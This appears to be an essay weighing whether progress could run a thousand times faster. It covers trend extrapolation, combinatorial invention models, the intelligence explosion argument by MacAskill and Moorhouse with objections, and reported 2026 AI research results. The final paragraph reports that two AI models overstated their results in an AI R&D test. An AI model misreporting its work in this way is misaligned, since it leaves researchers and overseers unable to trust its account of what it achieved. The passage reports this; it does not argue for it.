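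In each case, the forecaster couldn't tell from a close fit to past data when the cause of the growth would change. Population grew hyperbolically as long as more output led to more people, which is the link at the centre of Kremer's model. That link was already weakening in some countries before 1960. French and British families had become smaller in the nineteenth century as their countries grew richer, but this didn't show in world totals. Kurzweil's chart of computing prices likewise gave no way to predict that heat would stop engineers from speeding up processors after 2004.

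Knowing a trend's causes can also show how it might resume. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the singularity by interrupting the supply of new researchers. He suggests that AI could restart the process by letting people turn money directly into researchers.

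## The argument for change a thousand times faster

If progress ran a thousand times as fast as its twentieth-century average, a century's worth would take about five weeks. Penicillin took sixteen and a half years to get from Fleming's observation to American pharmacies, and at this pace it would take six days. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last 19 minutes. If the pace doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil proposes, progress would reach this speed around 2072, and by 2100 a century's worth would take about five days.

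Kurzweil gets there by extending a trend. Written out in full, the argument from history has four premises:

1. Breakthroughs per year rose through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.
2. The rise follows a stable curve, so we can extend it.
3. The cause of the rise, progress feeding on itself, will persist.
4. Nothing slow will hold it back.

### The rise and the curve

The best support for the first premise is that several counts with different rules all show a rise. In both Huebner's chronology and the lists of basic innovations, the yearly number roughly doubled each century. Better records of recent times may explain part of the rise, but the main objection is that the rise is slow. A rate that doubles every century takes a thousand years to grow a thousandfold.

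The second premise fits single technologies better than it fits invention as a whole. Many single technologies have improved by a steady percentage for decades. For invention as a whole, *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) compared the yearly growth in US patents with the total so far, from 1835 to 2010. During the Industrial Revolution, growth was proportional to the total, which makes it exponential. From then until about 1990, it was proportional to the square root of the total, which is slower than exponential. After that it was roughly proportional to the square of the total, which is hyperbolic, and a curve fitted to the data since 1980 reached infinity in 2027.

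At the end of each period, extending the current curve would have given a wrong forecast. The latest curve implies about twelve times as many patents by 2026 as in 2010. At the 2020 pace of 352,000 grants a year, the total would not have doubled. Solé and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide which years to fit, because changes in patent-office policy affect the numbers.

### "3,000 times the impact"

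McKinsey Global Institute's *The four global forces breaking all the trends*, an excerpt from a 2015 book, puts the impact of today's changes at "roughly 3,000 times" that of the Industrial Revolution. This widely quoted figure is far larger than anything in the counts of breakthroughs. It comes from multiplying ten times the speed by 300 times the scale.

The speed comes from a comparison of how long countries took to double their income per head once they began to industrialise. A chart in McKinsey's *Industrial Internet of Things Impact and Adoption* gives the figures:

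| Country | Years to double income per head | Population at the start (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 154 | 9 |
| Germany | 65 | 28 |
| United States | 53 | 10 |
| Japan | 33 | 48 |
| India | 16 | 822 |
| China | 12 | 1,023 |
| South Korea | 10 | 22 |

India doubled its income about ten times as fast as Britain had, and China about 13 times as fast. The scale is the ratio of the number of people involved in each change. Richard Dobbs, one of the book's authors, says in IBTimes UK's *McKinsey* that the Industrial Revolution involved 10 million people and the changes in emerging markets involve three billion.

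The product therefore combines how fast incomes are doubling with how many people's incomes are doubling. For any one person, the change is only about ten times as fast. By the same method, China's growth had nearly 1,500 times the impact of Britain's. South Korea grew faster, but its growth had only 38 times the impact of Britain's, almost entirely because it has fewer people than China.

The speed measures catch-up growth. Britain's income grew slowly partly because its engineers still had to invent and improve the steam engine, the railway and much else, while South Korea and China could buy or copy existing machines. A poor country can double its income in a decade with techniques that richer countries have used for generations, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast people are inventing.

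The excerpt doesn't mention AI. Its four forces are the growth of cities in emerging markets, technology, ageing populations and global connections. In the book passage quoted by WorkingNation, the numbers describe an "economic acceleration". The education blogger Downes quotes an article that attributes the same figures to McKinsey's research on AI, with AI "contributing to" a transformation ten times as fast and 300 times as large. That wording is just about defensible because technology was one of the four forces, but a reader would naturally take the figures as an estimate of AI's effect.

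In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They were warning about the future, whereas McKinsey's factor of ten measured growth in countries that were catching up.

### Inventions made from other inventions

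The best support for the third premise, that progress feeds on itself, is that most inventions combine earlier ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190 and 40 can form 780. If people turn a fixed share of all pairs into new inventions each year, the number they add is proportional to the square of the total, which makes growth hyperbolic.

In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) built a model in which any group of existing items can produce a new one. Items also disappear, as carriages did after the car, at a constant rate. They proved that the number of items must either fall to zero or reach infinity in a finite time. If nothing disappears, the number always reaches infinity.

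In one example from Steel and colleagues, which starts with ten items and loses none, the number of items takes about 242 units of time on average to reach infinity. Their formula implies that about 195 of those units pass before there are 100 items, and another 47 before there are 1,000. The rest takes less than a hundredth of a unit. They see the same pattern in the history of tools, which changed very slowly for over two million years and then multiplied into billions of kinds.

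Old inventions can also become useless for making new ones without disappearing. Solé and colleagues assumed that each new invention combines k earlier ones, and that an invention's chance of being one of them falls as later inventions accumulate. If the chance is proportional to (number of later inventions)^(−γ), the total N grows as

dN/dt = constant × N^(k(1 − γ))

and reaches infinity only if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1. A higher γ means faster ageing:

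| Inventions combined (k) | Ageing (γ) | dN/dt proportional to | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | N² | hyperbolic |
| 3 | 0.5 | N^1.5 | hyperbolic |
| 2 | 0.5 | N | exponential |
| 2 | 0.75 | N^0.5 | slower than exponential |

They also tried a faster kind of ageing, in which each later invention cuts an older one's usefulness by a constant percentage. Inventors can then draw on only a limited number of recent inventions, so the number of useful combinations eventually stops growing and inventions arrive at a constant rate. The curve looks hyperbolic for a long time before that, so a record that ends during this early stage can't show whether growth will keep accelerating or become linear.

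The main objection to the premise is that someone has to find out which combinations are useful. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

Even unlimited testing might not make growth explosive. Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured falling research productivity, treats each combination of ingredients as a random draw in Jones (2022), *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 possible recipes, and 20 allow over a million. But if quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are rare, the best of a million draws is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. The quality of the best recipe therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though each new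 ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Jones shows that this kind of combination produces exponential economic growth, which never becomes infinite.

Progress can therefore keep leading to more progress, but growth will speed up only if the capacity to develop and test ideas also grows quickly. In the past, that capacity grew because the population grew, and later because a larger share of people did research. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, so further acceleration would require a new supply of researchers.

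### A century in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI will provide that supply. Their argument, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), doesn't depend on counting past breakthroughs or fitting a curve to them. It has five steps:

1. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year.
2. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers would do the same work, is on course to grow at least 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
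3. AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
4. From then on, total research effort will grow at roughly AI's rate.
5. More research effort brings faster progress, though with diminishing returns.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because the first grows 2,400 percent a year and the second 4 percent. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years, so AI's grows about 80 times as fast.

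For the fifth step they use an equation that economists apply to growth in general:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ / A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The paper sets λ to 0.75, so ten times as many researchers working at once produce only 5.6 times the progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. It sets β to 2.4, which makes further progress harder as technology advances. With these values, if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year.

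Fitting a century of such progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Even then, research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold in a decade, and produces over 300 years' worth of progress.

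They accept that this is too simple, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. They expect fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. They think AI could partly make up for the delays by designing better experiments, reusing old data and replacing some tests with simulations. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, still far below the ten-millionfold growth in their conservative scenario. They conclude that a century of progress in less than a decade is more likely than not.

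This argument also extends trends, because it assumes that AI's costs will keep falling and its chips will keep multiplying, but it leaves a wide margin for those trends to slow down. Its assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one is more doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in a standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Cheaper copies of the same AI would eventually be held up by tasks it can't do at all, so AI would also have to become more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to, and didn't include those gains in their 25-fold figure.

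### What a further hundredfold would need

A century in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. Kurzweil's figure is a hundred times larger again, and the same equation can show what that would take. The sums below are not MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but they use three versions of the equation that they discuss. In the simplest, only thinking matters. In another, equipment and physical work make up 30 percent of what goes into research and don't grow. In a version they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, experiments that must follow one another limit research so much that each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. The table gives the research effort needed to reach each pace, as a multiple of today's:

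| Pace of progress | Time for a century's worth | Only thinking matters | Fixed equipment | Experiments in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 years | 22 | 80 | 160,000 |
| 100 times | 1 year | 460 | 6,400 | 10^57 |
| 1,000 times | 5 weeks | 10,000 | 520,000 | 10^578 |

The three versions give different figures for a tenfold speed-up, but all three are within the range of growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. For a thousandfold speed-up, the figure in the last column is impossible, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that, in the version in that column, even the case for a tenfold speed-up becomes unclear once they account for ideas getting harder to find.

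Research effort also has to keep growing after it reaches the required level, because each advance makes the next one harder. If progress depends only on thinking, effort has to double about every two years to sustain a tenfold pace, and about every six days to sustain a thousandfold pace. The faster doubling adds up to 10^17-fold growth in a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's most rapid scenario, that much growth takes a decade.

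If AI research effort kept growing 25-fold a year instead, progress would settle at about 80 times today's pace, or a century's worth every 15 months. That is far faster than anything in the historical record, but less than a tenth of the claimed thousandfold speedup.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth in AI can stay fast for long enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he responds to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who argued that AI could improve itself until it was vastly more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. In one of Bostrom's models, the AI's intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

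Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained growth this fast would be extraordinary, so its defenders need unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single slow step can hold up a whole process.
- Energy, materials and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
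- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for relying on one example. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person didn't. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that small gains in ability will keep producing large gains in AI.

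Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote a reply to critics like Thorstad, which they introduced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend, and argue that even the weak version would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes the strong version plausible.

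Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but AI progress could still keep accelerating if better software increases the amount of AI research each chip can do quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. With a fixed number of chips, this happens if λ is greater than β. For the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, which is far from meeting that condition. Software may be different, because studies of several kinds of software found that doubling the research effort usually more than doubled performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI would speed up its own development in this way.

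A reader of the forum post objected that adding copies of an AI isn't like adding people, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and scientific progress often comes from disagreement. The post's author replied that a growing company has to hire less and less talented people, while every copy of a brilliant engineer is equally brilliant and can learn new things. This dispute is about the value of λ in the equation. If copies get in each other's way so little that λ is 1, a thousandfold pace initially needs a thousand times the research effort. If λ is 0.5, it needs a million times as much.

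*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) accounts for the time an AI needs to build its successor, which most of these models leave out. If this time stays fixed, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, like Kurzweil's double exponential. Ord expects such a period to end when developers can no longer shorten the time between generations. Progress a thousand times faster doesn't require infinite growth, but if an AI took three months to train its successor, the world would have to make 250 years of progress with each generation.

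*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but agrees with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The paper expects growth to run into limits and level off in an S-curve long before it approaches infinity.

The fifth objection is the weakest, because a steady rise on one scale can be a sudden change on another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions, and that 18 months later the best models did better than experts. A hospital or laboratory that needs expert answers would have found the later models very useful after having no use for GPT-4.

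Thorstad's objections matter much more for a thousandfold speed-up than for a tenfold one. Making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to double about nine times in ten years. Reaching a thousandfold pace and sustaining it for a year would take about 70 doublings, and the obstacles he describes could interfere with each one.

### A proof, a drug trial and a power station

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the best support for the fourth premise, that nothing slow will hold progress back. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be fast even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced quickly. They caution that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap.

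The main objection is that many technologies need both fast and slow steps. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast, as Thorstad points out. In general,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that can't be shortened)

A project can go ten times faster only if the steps that can't be sped up take at most 10 percent of its current time. For it to go a thousand times faster, those steps can take at most 0.1 percent, which is less than four days for a project that now takes ten years.

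A mathematical proof can come close to meeting this condition. Finding one takes only thought and computing, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. More or faster computers speed up both the finding and the checking.

A drug trial can't always run a thousand times faster. If doctors need to know whether patients are still healthy after a year, the trial takes at least a year. Running a hundred trials at once produces more drugs but doesn't bring the first one any sooner. Simulations may eventually replace some trials, but researchers would first have to compare the simulations' predictions with what happens to real patients.

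Institutions add their own delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US drug regulator must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. At a thousandfold pace, the world would make 41 years of progress in that time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station takes one to three years to build, even without permit delays. At a thousand times that pace, it would have to be built in 9 to 26 hours. Their fastest example of a large construction project is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. Construction time also affects AI itself, because more AI research requires more chips and electricity.

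MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build factories that build more robots, so that industrial output might double every few years or even months. To show that something complex can copy itself much faster, they point out that a population of fruit flies in ideal conditions can double its total weight in less than a week. For change to be a thousand times faster, research effort would have to double about that fast. If the supply of electricity and chips had to keep up, industry would have to grow at about the same rate.

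People also have to start using what researchers invent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast they change the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, compares AI with steam, electricity and computing, and expects its full economic effect to take time because companies must reorganise their work. This delay matters for Kurzweil's claim, which is about change in the world rather than the number of inventions.

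### AI and research in 2026

Mathematics now gives the strongest evidence that AI can remove an old limit on research. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

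Other old problems were solved in the same week. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, describes two of them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). OpenAI's AI found a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, which planners use to allocate limited resources. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in many dimensions. Lean confirmed the disproof. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas.

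Solving a problem that stood for 167 years doesn't amount to 167 years of progress, because mathematicians solved many others in the meantime. Some of the burst may also come from a backlog of famous problems built up over decades, which a new method that can solve many of them will clear quickly at first. Even so, several results of this importance within days is far above the usual pace, and is what we would expect if AI had greatly increased the supply of mathematical talent.

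These results apply only to mathematics and theoretical computer science, where proofs don't require a laboratory, so they don't show how fast AI can improve medicine, energy or manufacturing.

The evidence on AI research is more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

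If those tasks made up all of research, and AI did its 46 percent instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would need AI to do 90 percent of the work, and a thousandfold speed-up would need 99.9 percent. The real gain in October was probably smaller, because people also spend time checking the agents' work and some research takes much longer than four hours. But AI's share doubled in seven months, so a small speed-up in 2026 is weak evidence about the speed-up in 2030.

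MacAskill and Moorhouse's feedback loop also requires AI to invent better ways of building AI. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had also already seen the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it.

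The two models' reports also overstated their results. Lean would reject a proof with a gap, but to test a new training method, researchers have to pay for the computing and wait for the training run to finish.
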